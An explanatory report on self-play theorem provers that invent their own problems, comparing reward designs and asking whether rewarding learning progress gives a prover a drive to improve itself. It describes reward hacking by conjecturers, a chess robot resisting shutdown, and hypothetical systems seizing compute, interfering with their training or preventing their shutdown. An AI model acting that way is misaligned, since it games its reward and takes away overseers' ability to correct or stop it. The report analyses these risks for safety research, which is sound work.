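# Does rewarding a theorem prover for its own learning progress give it a drive to improve itself?

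## Provers that set their own problems, and the argument about self-improvement

Automated theorem proving is the branch of computer science that builds programs to find mathematical proofs. Many of these programs are now large language models, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, and they improve by practice. The model attempts thousands of problems, a second program checks the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what succeeded. People have not written enough problems at the right level, so some developers let the system invent its own, and a few reward it according to how much the invented problems improve its proving.

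That reward is relevant to an old argument in AI safety, the study of how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it. Writers in the field have long expected almost any capable system with a goal to try to improve itself, because becoming more capable would help it achieve that goal. A prover rewarded for getting better seems to have that tendency built in, but whether it does depends on how the training works.

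### Formal proofs and the programs that check them

A formal proof gives the statement and every step, including those a textbook would leave to the reader, in a language with fixed rules, so that a program can check whether each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. Asterisk's *Automating Math* describes the usual tool, an interactive theorem prover or "proof assistant", as a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can read. Lean is the best known of these languages, and Isabelle is another.

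A textbook can prove in one line that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean, the author has to define "even", give the number whose double equals the sum, and justify rearranging the terms with laws of arithmetic already in Lean. Lean's proof checker accepts the proof only if every step follows. In systems that work on code or numerical answers, a "verifier" plays the same role, for example by running the code.

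Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, write the checker as a function Ver(x, y), which takes a statement x and a candidate proof y and returns 1 for "correct" or 0 for "incorrect". The prover, the model that tries to prove the statements, draws each proof from a probability distribution over possible proofs. Its success rate on x is the probability that the checker accepts the proof it draws. Trainers estimate this probability by letting the prover try several times. If the checker accepts 4 of 16 attempts, the solve rate s is 0.25.

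The checker can mark a proof without human help, even if nobody has proved the statement before. This is an advantage over mathematics in ordinary prose. Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) observe in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* that the standard benchmarks kept to problems with numerical answers because arguments in natural language are so hard to grade.

### The loop

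In reinforcement learning, a program tries something and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. The training algorithm then adjusts the program's parameters to make choices that led to high reward more likely and those that led to low reward less likely. After many repetitions, the program behaves in ways that nobody programmed, and its behavior depends heavily on what the reward measures.

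The natural reward for a prover is the checker's verdict. Choosing the problems is harder, because a prover learns almost nothing from those it always solves or never solves. If every attempt at a statement fails, the prover has no correct proof to learn from, and no attempt that did better than the others. If every attempt succeeds, training only reinforces what the prover already does. The useful problems are the ones it solves some of the time, and these change as it improves. A statement with a solve rate of 0.1 early in training may be routine later. Dong and Ma (2025) write in *STP* that provers practising on a limited stock of problems quickly stop improving, because correct proofs of the remaining problems are too scarce. Learners outside mathematics also need a curriculum, a sequence of tasks matched to their present level. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of robots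 that go on learning after deployment, notes that a self-generated task is useful only if it is neither trivial nor unsolvable.

Board games avoid much of this trouble. The rules of Go fix the starting position, and a program that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength. In mathematics, a person or a program has to choose which statements are worth trying to prove, because the rules, as Poesia and colleagues point out, determine only whether a proof is correct.

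The conjecturer, which can be a separate model or a role the prover takes on, invents statements for the prover to work on. (Papers also call the conjecturer the "proposer" or "teacher", and the prover the "solver" or "student".) In a typical round, the conjecturer writes a batch of statements, often variants of known theorems. The prover attempts each one several times, and the checker marks the attempts. The prover then trains on the correct proofs. The share of attempts that succeed on a statement, called its solve rate, shows how hard it was for the current prover. The conjecturer also trains, on a signal that favours useful problems, before the next round begins.

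Programs have picked their own mathematical questions since at least the 1970s, when Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician arrived at the notion of a prime number, though it never tried to prove its conjectures. Minimo, a system by Poesia and colleagues, both makes conjectures and tries to prove them. It starts with a randomly initialized language model and only the axioms of a domain, such as propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory. The model generates conjectures, with a filter that keeps them grammatical, and also guides the search for proofs. It aims for conjectures that are hard for the current prover but provable within its search budget. A search that fails to prove its target has usually proved something else along the way, so the training procedure relabels the attempt as a successful proof of that other statement, and the prover can learn even from conjectures it never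 solves. With training, the agents got better at proving theorems from a logic textbook and a teaching game for Lean, none of which they had seen in training.

*STP* (Dong and Ma) brought the loop to large pre-trained models. One system acts as both conjecturer and prover, and it learns to conjecture statements that it can currently only just prove. After generating 51.3 billion tokens (word fragments) in training, it proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a collection written in Lean. The previous best system, which practised only on given problems, proved 13.1%. *CompassPlay* (2026) instead trains separate conjecturer and prover models, both starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model, with a list of 3,323 Lean theorems as the target.

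Chen and Li give a theoretical explanation of why such a loop should keep going. They treat all theorems as points in a network and link two of them when every prover of the relevant kind has nearly the same success rate on both. A conjecturer that moves at random from proved theorems to their neighbours will then give the prover new statements of about the right difficulty. If every finite cluster of theorems has enough links leading out of it relative to its size, the number of theorems the prover can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

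That result is about an idealised network, and even where it holds, the number of theorems a system proves can overstate its progress. A prover can add theorems without end by doing longer and longer sums. Chen and Li report that this happens in practice, with Minimo's conjecturer drifting towards longer and more complicated statements instead of deeper ones, and STP needing filters to remove artificially complicated conjectures. The conjecturer and prover cooperate, so there is no opponent to penalise dull problems, and the quality of the problems therefore depends heavily on what the conjecturer is rewarded for.

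These papers use "self-improvement" to mean that a model's scores rise when it trains on data it has generated itself. Engineers choose the training algorithm, start it and stop it. In the safety literature, the same term means that a system acts to become more capable because it expects the added capability to serve its goals. A training loop can raise a model's scores without the model trying to become more capable.

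### Why theorists expect capable systems to improve themselves

The safety argument starts from consequentialist goals. A system has such a goal when it chooses actions for their expected effect on some outcome. For example, it might predict how many theorems each of several courses of action would lead to, and choose the one with the most. A prover that writes the next line of a proof because similar lines worked before need not have such a goal, at least not about anything beyond the proof.

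A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps the system achieve something else. Some instrumental goals, called convergent instrumental goals, serve a wide range of final goals, much as money helps people with different ambitions.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) lists self-improvement first among the drives it describes. Omohundro defines a drive as a tendency that will be present in a sufficiently advanced system unless someone explicitly counteracts it. This definition does not involve urges or feelings, and it allows for a designer to remove a drive, though Omohundro thought self-improvement would be very hard to remove.

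Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his conference talk on the paper, explains why he expected this. Most actions affect one situation, while a change to a system's own software or hardware affects everything the system does afterwards. A program that makes its algorithms more efficient, or learns faster within its domain, performs better from then on. But a careless change could also alter the system's goals for good, so Omohundro expected such systems to study themselves closely before changing anything. He did not expect barriers to prevent a self-modification that would serve the system's goals, because the system would treat them as one more problem to solve, perhaps by building a separate program to do what it could not do itself.

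Omohundro meant his argument to apply to systems with any goal and any architecture, and he explicitly included theorem provers. His main example was a chess robot that resists being switched off because it can't play chess while it is off.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the more careful version of the argument. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some instrumental goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Cognitive enhancement is one of these goals because better reasoning tends to produce better decisions, which make the agent more likely to achieve its final goal. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. He gave the example of filing a tax return, which is a fairly convergent goal for people in modern societies even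 though nobody has a drive to do it.

Bostrom qualifies his thesis about cognitive enhancement. Enhancement takes time, effort and computation, so an agent may reasonably decide against it. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may also have little use for intelligence of its own. By the same reasoning, a system whose only final goal is to prove one particular theorem, and which can call on a stronger prover, has little reason to become a stronger prover itself. Bostrom says enhancement has very high value only in a special case, when an agent has fairly unbounded goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence. He also expects more intelligent agents to recognise their instrumental reasons more reliably, and he mostly discusses an agent far more intelligent than any human. His thesis is therefore a weak guide to what a 7-billion-parameter model will do.

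*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) still makes the general claim, listing self-improvement beside self-preservation and power-seeking as subgoals that would help with almost any goal. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) tried to give a mathematical basis for a related claim about resources. Their model agent picks, from all the strategies its resources allow, the one with the highest utility (a number that ranks outcomes). Extra resources can only add to the available strategies, so the agent gathers them whenever they allow a better strategy without a lasting loss, unless its utility function gives it a specific reason not to. The theorems are simple, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares say, and they assume that the system is an agent choosing strategies for their outcomes, which is the assumption most in doubt for a trained prover.

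Others dispute the claim itself. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, challenges the appeal to instrumental convergence in arguments that AI systems will seek power. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, accepts the standard reasoning but argues that if a more capable system threatens less capable humans, it threatens its own less capable predecessor for the same reasons. Suppose a machine's goal counts only the paper clips that machine makes, and it builds a better machine with the same goal. The new machine's goal counts only its own paper clips, so the two compete for steel. Salib concludes that systems of roughly human ability would see the danger and hold off until they knew how to ensure that an improved version would serve their goals. His argument would not apply to a system that could improve itself before it could recognise the risk.

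### The argument about provers

Put the learning loop beside this literature and an argument suggests itself. It has four premises.

1. The reward pays for the system's later proving ability.
2. Training on that reward produces a system that aims at that ability.
3. That aim carries the hazards ascribed to self-improvement as a convergent instrumental goal.
4. Nothing in the set-up confines the means.

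If all four hold, a prover in such a loop would have reason to improve its own ability in ways its designers never intended, such as taking more computing power, interfering with its own training, or preventing anyone from stopping it.

The designers' own words give Premise 1 some support. *Absolute Zero*, a 2025 paper on a system that sets itself coding tasks, describes a single model that learns to propose tasks that "maximize its own learning progress". However, this description comes from the abstract and doesn't establish what the reward formula measures, and many conjecturers are rewarded for a problem's difficulty rather than for any improvement it brings. Where conjecturer and prover are separate models, a conjecturer rewarded for improvement is rewarded for the prover's improvement, not its own.

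Premise 2 is a claim about what training instils, which is much stronger than the observation that training works. Premise 3 also has a gap, because Omohundro and Bostrom discuss improvement as a means to some further goal, while a reward for learning progress would make improvement the goal itself. Premise 4 is an engineering question, and the answer will differ between a model that can only write proofs and one that can run commands on a computer.

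No published work appears to make this argument about theorem provers. The four premises are this report's reconstruction from the general ones, and none of the writers above proposed them. Several sources come close. Benson-Tilsen and Soares recall a speculation by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, about a machine that sets out to prove the Riemann Hypothesis and consumes the Earth to build supercomputers for the search. But that machine's goal is to prove the theorem, and it isn't rewarded for getting better at proving. A LessWrong forum question titled *Absolute Zero: Alpha Zero for LLM* asks how safety researchers should think about a learner that expands its own range of tasks. The concern there is which tasks the learner might take on, not what it is rewarded for. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, discusses mathematics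 and runaway self-improvement together, but his question is about capability. He argues that recent AI results in mathematics, though impressive, do not show that AI can sustain autonomous self-improvement. His argument leaves open what a system would aim at if someone trained it on a reward for improvement.

There are three obvious replies, all directed at premise 4. The episode reply is that reward counts only within a limited stretch of activity, the episode, so the system has no reason to seek improvement that would pay off after the episode ends. The budget reply is that the system has a fixed allowance of computation and can earn only so much reward, so it has little to gain by seeking more. The checker reply is that the reward depends on formally correct proofs, so the system can earn it only by proving theorems.

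## What the rewards in actual systems pay for

Premise 1 is that the system is rewarded for its later proving ability. Whether that is true depends on the reward's formula. One way to test a formula is to imagine that the engineers switch off the prover's learning and leave the rest of the loop running. A prover that cannot learn cannot improve, so a reward for improvement should drop to zero. In most published systems, the conjecturer would keep receiving rewards as before.

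### Rewards for difficulty

Most developers want the conjecturer to propose statements that the prover can only just prove. An early example is Minimo, a 2024 system by Poesia and colleagues that starts from bare axioms and does not reward conjecturing. Whenever its search finds a proof, Minimo computes how probable that proof was under the current prover. Improbable proofs count as hard, and the search does tend to take longer to find them. Minimo labels the least probable tenth of each batch "hard", the most probable half "trivial", and the rest "easy". The model then trains on the statements and their labels so that it can write a hard one on request.

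Minimo's conjecturer learns by imitating labelled examples. The labels record how hard each proof was for the current prover to find, not what the prover gained from it. The prover's search budget was 1,000 expansions, each of which extends the tree of partial proofs. Over five rounds of 200 conjectures, the average proof in group theory grew from 2.67 steps to 5, and the longest from 4 to 9. These numbers are small compared with the results of later systems.

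Dong and Ma's STP has the same target. *Absolute Zero* turns it into an explicit formula. Its tasks are small puzzles about Python programs, such as predicting a program's output. For a task with solve rate s, the proposing role earns

reward = 1 − s, if 0 < s < 1
reward = 0, if s = 0 or s = 1

With eight attempts, a task the model solves once earns a reward of 0.875, a task it solves four times earns 0.5, and a task it always solves earns nothing. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to tasks the model solves only once, although according to the paper, tasks of moderate difficulty earn the most.

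The paper calls this a "learnability reward" and introduces it as the improvement to expect from training on the task. But the formula uses only s, which the trainer measures before any training on the task. It is sensible to assume that difficulty predicts improvement, but calculating the reward doesn't test that assumption on any particular task. If the engineers switched off learning, the same tasks would receive the same rewards. With learning switched on, the reward for any fixed task shrinks as the model gets better at it, so the conjecturer has to keep finding harder tasks to get the same reward.

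A reward of this kind can still lead to a lot of learning. Training on coding tasks it had generated itself raised one 7-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score by 10.9 percentage points, and a version specialised in code gained 15.2 points. The improvement comes from the model's training on the tasks and doesn't require rewarding the conjecturer for improvement.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, add a second factor. Their system, Self-Guided Self-Play, gives the conjecturer a theorem that the prover has not yet proved and asks for a simpler, related statement. (STP's conjecturer starts from theorems the prover has already proved.) A third model, the guide, then scores the statement between 0 and 1 for how closely it relates to the unproved theorem and how cleanly it is put. The reward is

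reward = (1 − s) × guide score

with zero for statements that the prover never proves and for the easiest 30% of the batch. A statement with a solve rate of 0.25 and a guide score of 0.8 earns 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, before the trainer rescales the rewards within each batch.

Bailey and colleagues ran the loop for 200 rounds on 3,323 Lean theorems, with eight attempts at every theorem in each round. Their 7-billion-parameter prover solved more of the theorems over the run than a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family solved in four attempts each. That comparison favors the small model, which had trained on those same theorems and made well over a thousand attempts at each. A fairer comparison is with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same theorems, without invented problems. Curves fitted to the two runs give Self-Guided Self-Play a 7% higher eventual solve rate. It also solved almost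 a tenth of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved, though by then it had made twice as many attempts.

In one control experiment that bears directly on premise 1, Bailey and colleagues removed both the guide and the unproved theorem, leaving the conjecturer with only the difficulty reward. It wrote many statements at the right level of difficulty, and the prover trained on them, but the prover solved no more of the target theorems than it did without invented statements. A conjecturer can therefore earn a high difficulty reward without improving the ability its designers care about.

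When the unproved theorem was restored and only the guide was missing, the loop did beat ordinary reinforcement learning. Adding the guide raised the fitted limit from 65.5% to 67.1%. That gain is only slightly larger than the fits' 1.1-point uncertainty, but the version with the guide also led throughout training. Without the guide, the conjecturer drifted into writing long, contorted statements.

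The guide score is closer to a measure of later ability than difficulty is, because it is higher for statements that look useful for a theorem the prover cannot yet prove. But a language model assigns the score by judging the statement's wording. This guide model gets no information about what the prover learned, and its parameters stay fixed throughout. Bailey and colleagues suggest training it on records of which invented problems soon led to a solved target, which would make it a predictor of learning progress.

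### A reward for measured gain

The direct way to reward improvement is to train the prover on the new problems and see whether it improves. *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called SOAR. The conjecturer and the prover start as copies of the same small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The reference set consists of competition problems that this model did not solve in any of 128 attempts. Each round runs as follows:

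1. The conjecturer writes 256 problems, each with its own answer, in four groups of 64. It never sees the reference problems.
2. For each group, the trainer copies the prover and gives the copy ten steps of reinforcement learning on that group.
3. The trainer tests the copy, and the prover it came from, on 64 problems drawn from the reference set.
4. Every problem in the group earns the difference between the two scores, averaged over four repetitions because such short training runs are noisy.
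5. The trainer throws the copies away and goes back to the original prover. If the average reward over the last three rounds exceeds 0.01, it instead promotes a copy trained on the best group, and that copy becomes the prover for later rounds.

Written as a formula, the reward for group X is

reward(X) = accuracy after training on X − accuracy before

If the prover solves 2 of the 64 reference problems before training and 5 after, the reward is 3/64, or about 0.047. After a promotion, the trainer measures improvement from the new starting point, so earlier gains no longer add to the reward.

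Sundaram and colleagues held back half of the hard problems for the final test. The table shows the share of these problems that fresh copies of the model solved at least once in 32 attempts, for two collections of competition problems, MATH and HARP. Even the untrained model solves a few, because a new set of attempts sometimes succeeds where 128 earlier ones failed.

| Training | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
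| None | 7.5% | 6.4% |
| Hard problems only | 9.6% | 8.2% |
| Hard problems, plus 128 from a conjecturer with a difficulty reward | 14.1% | 9.6% |
| Hard problems, plus 128 from a conjecturer with SOAR's reward | 19.1% | 11.2% |
| Hard problems, plus 6,750 human-written problems from MATH | 22.0% | 16.2% |

The third and fourth rows differ only in what the conjecturer's reward measured. The difficulty reward was again 1 − s. Its results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 7.5 points on MATH against 3.7 for SOAR's reward. This was partly because one of the three conjecturers trained on it wrote problems from which the prover learned almost nothing. The difficulty reward also narrowed the range of problems. A score that estimates the number of distinct ideas in a set of problems fell from about 35 for the untrained model to about 11, but stayed between 32 and 35 for conjecturers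 trained on SOAR's reward.

SOAR's reward passes the thought experiment, because with learning switched off, the trained copy would be identical to the original and the difference would be zero. The reward depends on later ability, measured after ten training steps, but only the ability to get the right final answer. SOAR involves no formal proofs; software compares the prover's answer with a stored one. For the invented problems, the stored answer is the conjecturer's own, and another language model judged only about a third of these answers to be correct. The prover still learned from the problems. The conjecturer's mistakes could not directly raise its reward, which depends on reference problems with human-supplied answers.

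SOAR rewards the conjecturer for improvement in another copy of the model. When Sundaram and colleagues tested a trained conjecturer on the hard problems, it did no better than the model it had started from, although it had become better at writing exercises. The reward is therefore for "the system's" later ability only if the system includes both models, and the conjecturer is not rewarded for its own mathematical ability.

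Measurement on this scale takes a lot of computation. Each round trains sixteen copies of the prover to produce four reward values, and a full run for this small model used 32 high-end graphics processors for 48 to 60 hours.

### A reward for estimated gain

*CompassPlay* replaces the trial training with a calculation. It starts from the prover's loss on a correct solution, a number that falls as the prover gives that solution a higher probability. The gradient of the loss lists, for each of the prover's parameters, how steeply the loss rises as that parameter increases. A trainer lowers the loss by subtracting a small multiple of the gradient from the parameters.

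Let θ stand for the prover's parameters, g for the gradient of the loss on a newly invented problem, and L for the average loss on the solutions in the reference set. A small training step on the new problem changes the parameters from θ to θ − ηg, where η is the step size. The benefit U of that step is the amount by which it lowers the reference loss:

U = L(θ) − L(θ − ηg)

Over a short distance, a smooth function changes by roughly its gradient times the distance moved. If h is the gradient of the reference loss, then

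L(θ − ηg) ≈ L(θ) − η⟨g, h⟩

where ⟨g, h⟩, the inner product, means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The error is of the order of η², which is negligible for a small enough step. Substituting this into the first equation leaves

U ≈ η⟨g, h⟩

The trainer can compute the right-hand side without taking the step. It needs the two gradients at the prover's present parameters and no trained copy. This is the first-order approximation to learning progress. The inner product also equals the length of g times the length of h times the cosine of the angle between them, and CompassPlay divides out the two lengths to get its reward:

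reward = cos(g, h) = ⟨g, h⟩ / (|g| |h|)

The result lies between −1 and 1. It is positive when a training step on the new problem would also help with the reference problems, zero when it would not affect them, and negative when it would do harm. Only problems that the prover solves in some but not all attempts are eligible for this reward, so problems are still filtered by difficulty.

An invented example shows how far the three kinds of reward can differ. Suppose the reference set consists of theorems in number theory, and the conjecturer proposes three statements. A is a short lemma about remainders, B is a longer induction about divisibility, and C is an identity whose proof relies on a trick that misleads the prover in number theory. The prover proves each in 2 of 8 attempts, so s = 0.25 and each earns a difficulty reward of 0.75. Suppose also that the prover has only two parameters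 and that the reference gradient h is (1, 0), which has length 1. To find the measured gain, the trainer takes three copies of the prover, each with 10% accuracy on the reference set, and trains one on a group of statements like A, one on a group like B and one on a group like C.

| Statement | Difficulty reward | Gradient g | Inner product with h | Cosine | Accuracy after training | Measured gain |
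|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 12% | +0.02 |
| B | 0.75 | (2.4, 3.2) | 2.4 | 0.6 | 16% | +0.06 |
| C | 0.75 | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | −0.6 | 9% | −0.01 |

For B, the inner product is 2.4 × 1 + 3.2 × 0 = 2.4. The length of g is the square root of 2.4² + 3.2², which is 4, so the cosine is 2.4 / 4 = 0.6. The difficulty reward gives B and C the same score, although B would help the prover most and C would set it back. The measured gain and the cosine both rule out C, but they rank different statements first. B gives the larger improvement because its gradient is four times as long, and the cosine ignores length.

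So the cosine estimates the direction of the gain but not its size. *CompassPlay* gives the reason that a conjecturer rewarded with the inner product can raise its reward with problems that merely have large gradients. In a single pair of runs, the inner product led on mathematics until about step 160 of 200, when the cosine overtook it. Over the last quarter of training, the cosine run averaged 48.1% on mathematics and 58.3% on coding, compared with 45.2% and 56.0% for the inner-product run.

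The thought experiment has a mixed result for CompassPlay. If the engineers switched off the prover's learning, CompassPlay would keep giving rewards, because a gradient exists even if it is never used to update the prover. The reward is a forecast of improvement, and no later measurement corrects the forecast. The forecast also assumes that the prover will imitate a correct solution to one problem, but the prover actually trains by reinforcement learning on a whole batch.

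The main test of the method used the *Absolute Zero* loop, with one 7-billion-parameter model both proposing and solving coding tasks. The reference set was 32 mathematics problems with known solutions, so the cosine reward favoured coding tasks that seemed likely to help with mathematics. Over three runs with different random seeds, the cosine reward beat the difficulty reward by 1.5 percentage points on coding (58.4% against 56.9%) and by 2.65 on mathematics (50.4% against 47.7%). On mathematics, the difficulty reward did no better than a single run with no reward for proposing tasks, which scored 48.0%.

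These gains are modest. The mathematics scores under the cosine reward had a standard deviation of 2.9 points between runs, which is larger than the gain. The cosine runs also used more computation, 95 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) against 71 for the difficulty runs. At 69 GPU-hours, near the end of the difficulty runs, the cosine runs led by about 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics.

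*CompassPlay* also includes a comparison with SOAR, which the experimenters rebuilt because its code was not public. Their version used 109 GPU-hours and scored below the untrained model on both coding and mathematics. This is weak evidence against measuring the gain directly, because they ran it only once and departed from the original recipe in five ways.

The Lean experiment is closer to theorem proving, but its reward is a less direct measure of later ability. It used the 3,323 theorems from Self-Guided Self-Play and had no outside collection of proofs to use as a reference set. Instead, the conjecturer starts from a theorem the prover has already proved, called the seed, and the prover's own proof of that seed is the reference. A high cosine means that practice on the new statement would make the prover more likely to repeat a proof it has already found. That may go along with a better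 grasp of neighbouring theorems, but the reward doesn't measure progress on any theorem the prover has yet to prove. The trainer also multiplies the cosine by a novelty factor, 1 minus the share of words the new statement has in common with its seed, because the conjecturer otherwise learned to copy the seed.

With that factor, CompassPlay proved as many theorems in 93 rounds as the difficulty reward did in 150, and used 40% fewer GPU-hours (2,787 against 4,652). By round 150 it had proved 2,031 theorems, and the difficulty reward 2,010. CompassPlay therefore added at most 21 theorems in its last 57 rounds, so it was faster but showed little sign of a higher limit. The experimenters ran each method once, so luck could account for some of the difference.

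### Valuing a library of theorems, and practising for one

Two other designs use problems the system poses itself, without rewarding a conjecturer for the prover's progress. In *Machine Learning and Information Theory Concepts Towards an AI Mathematician*, Bengio and Whitammer (2024) propose judging a body of theorems by how well it compresses mathematics. A good collection takes few bits to write down, yet many other provable statements follow from it within a set number of steps. A new theorem is valuable if adding it lets many more statements be proved within that limit. A clumsy variant of a theorem already in the collection has no value, because it adds length without bringing any other statement closer.

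This objective concerns the library and doesn't require a prover, so a theorem would be equally valuable whether the prover was weak, strong or no longer learning. Bengio and Whitammer also mention a related measure that does depend on a learner, which is how well a body of theorems, used as training data, would teach a model to guess which unseen statements are provable. The test might be a held-back part of Lean's mathematical library. A conjecturer rewarded for increasing that score would have a learning-progress reward, though the model would be learning to guess, not to prove. The essay reports no experiments. Bengio and Whitammer concede that the compression objective takes too much computation to calculate directly, and they suggest rough substitutes, such as counting how often later proofs use a theorem.

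AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, practises for the particular theorem it is trying to prove. According to Sundaram and colleagues, a language model writes variations on that theorem, and the prover trains on them as a curriculum. Bailey and colleagues report that this language model is a fixed version of Google's Gemini. It doesn't learn, so it needs no reward. The prover improves, but the engineers designed the practice to get one theorem proved, and no part of the reward depends on how much the practice helped.

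Bailey and colleagues tried a fixed conjecturer in their own loop. It did better than reinforcement learning without invented problems but worse than a conjecturer that learned. The prover soon mastered the kinds of statement the fixed model tended to write, so it had less and less useful practice. Developers who want long training runs therefore have a practical reason to train the conjecturer, and they then have to decide what to reward it for.

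### Where premise 1 holds

The table sets out what each conjecturer learns from, and what would happen to that signal if the prover stopped learning.

| System | What the conjecturer learns from | What the prover produces | If the prover stopped learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimo | Difficulty labels, no reward | Formal proofs | Labels unchanged |
| STP | Statements the prover only just proves | Formal proofs | Signal unchanged |
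| Absolute Zero | 1 − s | Answers about code | Reward unchanged |
| Self-Guided Self-Play | (1 − s) × guide score | Formal proofs | Reward unchanged |
| SOAR | Accuracy after training − accuracy before | Final answers | Zero |
| CompassPlay, coding | Cosine with 32 mathematics solutions | Answers about code | Reward still paid |
| CompassPlay, Lean | Cosine with the seed's proof × novelty | Formal proofs | Reward still paid |

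Premise 1 is false of the first four systems, including the one whose abstract mentions maximising learning progress. It holds for SOAR if "proving ability" includes getting answers right and "the system" includes both models. It holds approximately for CompassPlay's coding version, since the reward is an estimate. That version fits "its own learning progress" better than SOAR does, because a single model proposes the tasks, solves them and gains from the training. The Lean version satisfies the premise only weakly, because its estimate refers back to theorems the prover can already prove.

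None of these systems rewards a conjecturer for a measured gain in formal proving, which is the case the argument about self-improvement concerns. A developer could build one that does from existing parts, by keeping SOAR's procedure, replacing its competition problems with unproved Lean theorems, and using the proof checker to grade proofs before and after training. The main obstacle is the amount of computation, since every reward would require several training runs and thousands of attempted proofs.

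## Whether training on such a reward produces a system that aims at its own improvement

Suppose a developer builds the missing system, in which a conjecturer's reward is exactly the amount its problems add to the prover's success on a set of unproved theorems. Premise 1 would then hold. Premise 2, that the trained system would aim to improve the prover's ability, doesn't follow from the reward formula, because the formula is part of the training program and the conjecturer need not receive it as input.

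Three things are easily confused here: the quantity the designers reward, the behaviour the reward reinforces, and a goal that the trained system represents and plans for. The quantity might be the prover's gain on a reference set. The reinforced behaviour is whatever the conjecturer was doing when it scored highly. To have a goal, the system must represent some outcome and choose problems for their expected effect on it. *Two notions of a goal*, a LessWrong post, draws a similar distinction between success metrics and target states. The difference is clearest after training, when the agent no longer receives feedback but still acts on what it has learned.

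One of the control runs by Bailey and colleagues shows how far a system's behaviour can depart from what its reward was meant to encourage. They rewarded the conjecturer for difficulty and left out the guide. By late in training, more than 80% of its statements had conclusions joined by "or". Bailey and colleagues call this hacking the reward, which suggests intent, but the habit could have spread simply because such statements tended to score well.

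### Learning to help without knowing about the prover

A simple conjecturer can learn which problems score well without representing the prover's ability. For example, it might choose only among the statements A, B and C from the invented example above. Its only parameters are three numbers, one per statement, which all start at zero. The higher a statement's number, the more often the conjecturer proposes it. Each time it proposes a statement, it receives the measured gain as its score: +0.02 for A, +0.06 for B and −0.01 for C.

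A standard training rule raises a button's number when its score beats the average and lowers it when the score falls short. The average change for button i is

change = α × pᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄)

where α is the step size, pᵢ the probability of pressing the button, rᵢ its score and r̄ the average score, here about 0.023. With α = 10, the three numbers change by about −0.01, +0.12 and −0.11. If each probability is proportional to e raised to the button's number, the conjecturer goes from pressing each button a third of the time to pressing A 33%, B 37% and C 30% of the time. After many such steps it presses B almost always.

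The conjecturer has learned to choose the problem that helps the prover most, but none of its three numbers represents the prover or improvement. Training would have produced the same conjecturer if the same scores had come from a random table.

This conjecturer would even seem to follow the prover's progress, because it gradually moves to A once the prover has mastered B and gains nothing more from practising it. But it moves only after B's scores have fallen. A system that modelled the prover could switch before then, so switching early would be some evidence of a goal.

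The investment firm Amplify Partners relays an example from Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, about a teacher that earns its reward when the student succeeds half the time. The teacher can flip a coin and ask the student which side came up, which earns the reward but teaches the student nothing. A teacher that aimed at the student's learning would avoid this trick. A teacher that aimed at the reward would use it, and so might one that had no aim and had come across the trick by chance during training. Basing the reward on the student's measured gain would remove the trick, because guessing coin flips doesn't improve the student's mathematics, but the designers still would not know what the teacher was aiming at.

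Unlike three buttons, a language model was already trained on text about teachers, students and exams, so it could represent the prover's ability. People disagree about whether training on this reward would make it use that representation.

### The dispute over rewards and goals

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues against inferring a system's goals from its reward. He argues that reward determines which of the system's computations training strengthens, and that the system need not want reward or even know about it. Turner uses the term "reward optimizer" only for an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. His example is an agent that would choose the reward for eating pizza over the pizza itself.

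Turner limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a system's behaviour directly from its scores, without a model of the environment to plan with. The conjecturers in Self-Guided Self-Play and SOAR train with such methods, so his argument covers them. On his account, a learning-progress reward would strengthen whatever habits led to useful problems, such as splitting a theorem into cases or trying small numbers first. The system could become very good at posing problems that help a prover learn without having that learning as a goal.

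Evan Hubinger and four co-authors gave an influential argument on the other side in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Training searches through possible models for one that scores well, and the model it finds may itself work by searching. Such a model represents an objective, considers several actions and picks the one that serves the objective best. It can handle situations that a set of habits does not cover, so varied tasks should favour it. Hubinger and his co-authors call such a model a mesa-optimizer.

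Hubinger and his coauthors do not claim that the model's objective will match the reward. Training responds to what the model does, so any objective that leads to the same choices during training will earn the same reward. A conjecturer might aim to improve the prover, to get a high score, or to write problems that resemble good exercises, and any of these aims could lead it to write the same problem. Their argument therefore gives a reason to expect a sufficiently capable conjecturer to have some goal, but not the particular goal that Premise 2 requires.

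Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, point out that in almost any training environment, a model can do well by working out what the grader (the automated process that scores its output) rewards. The more environments a model trains in, the more likely it is to find this strategy and rely on it. Training can't easily remove the strategy, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards scores as well as one that does the task for its own sake.

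Turner used to argue that a system could hardly start seeking reward early in training, when it did not yet know what reward was. He has dropped that argument because language models already have the concept when reinforcement learning begins. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer.

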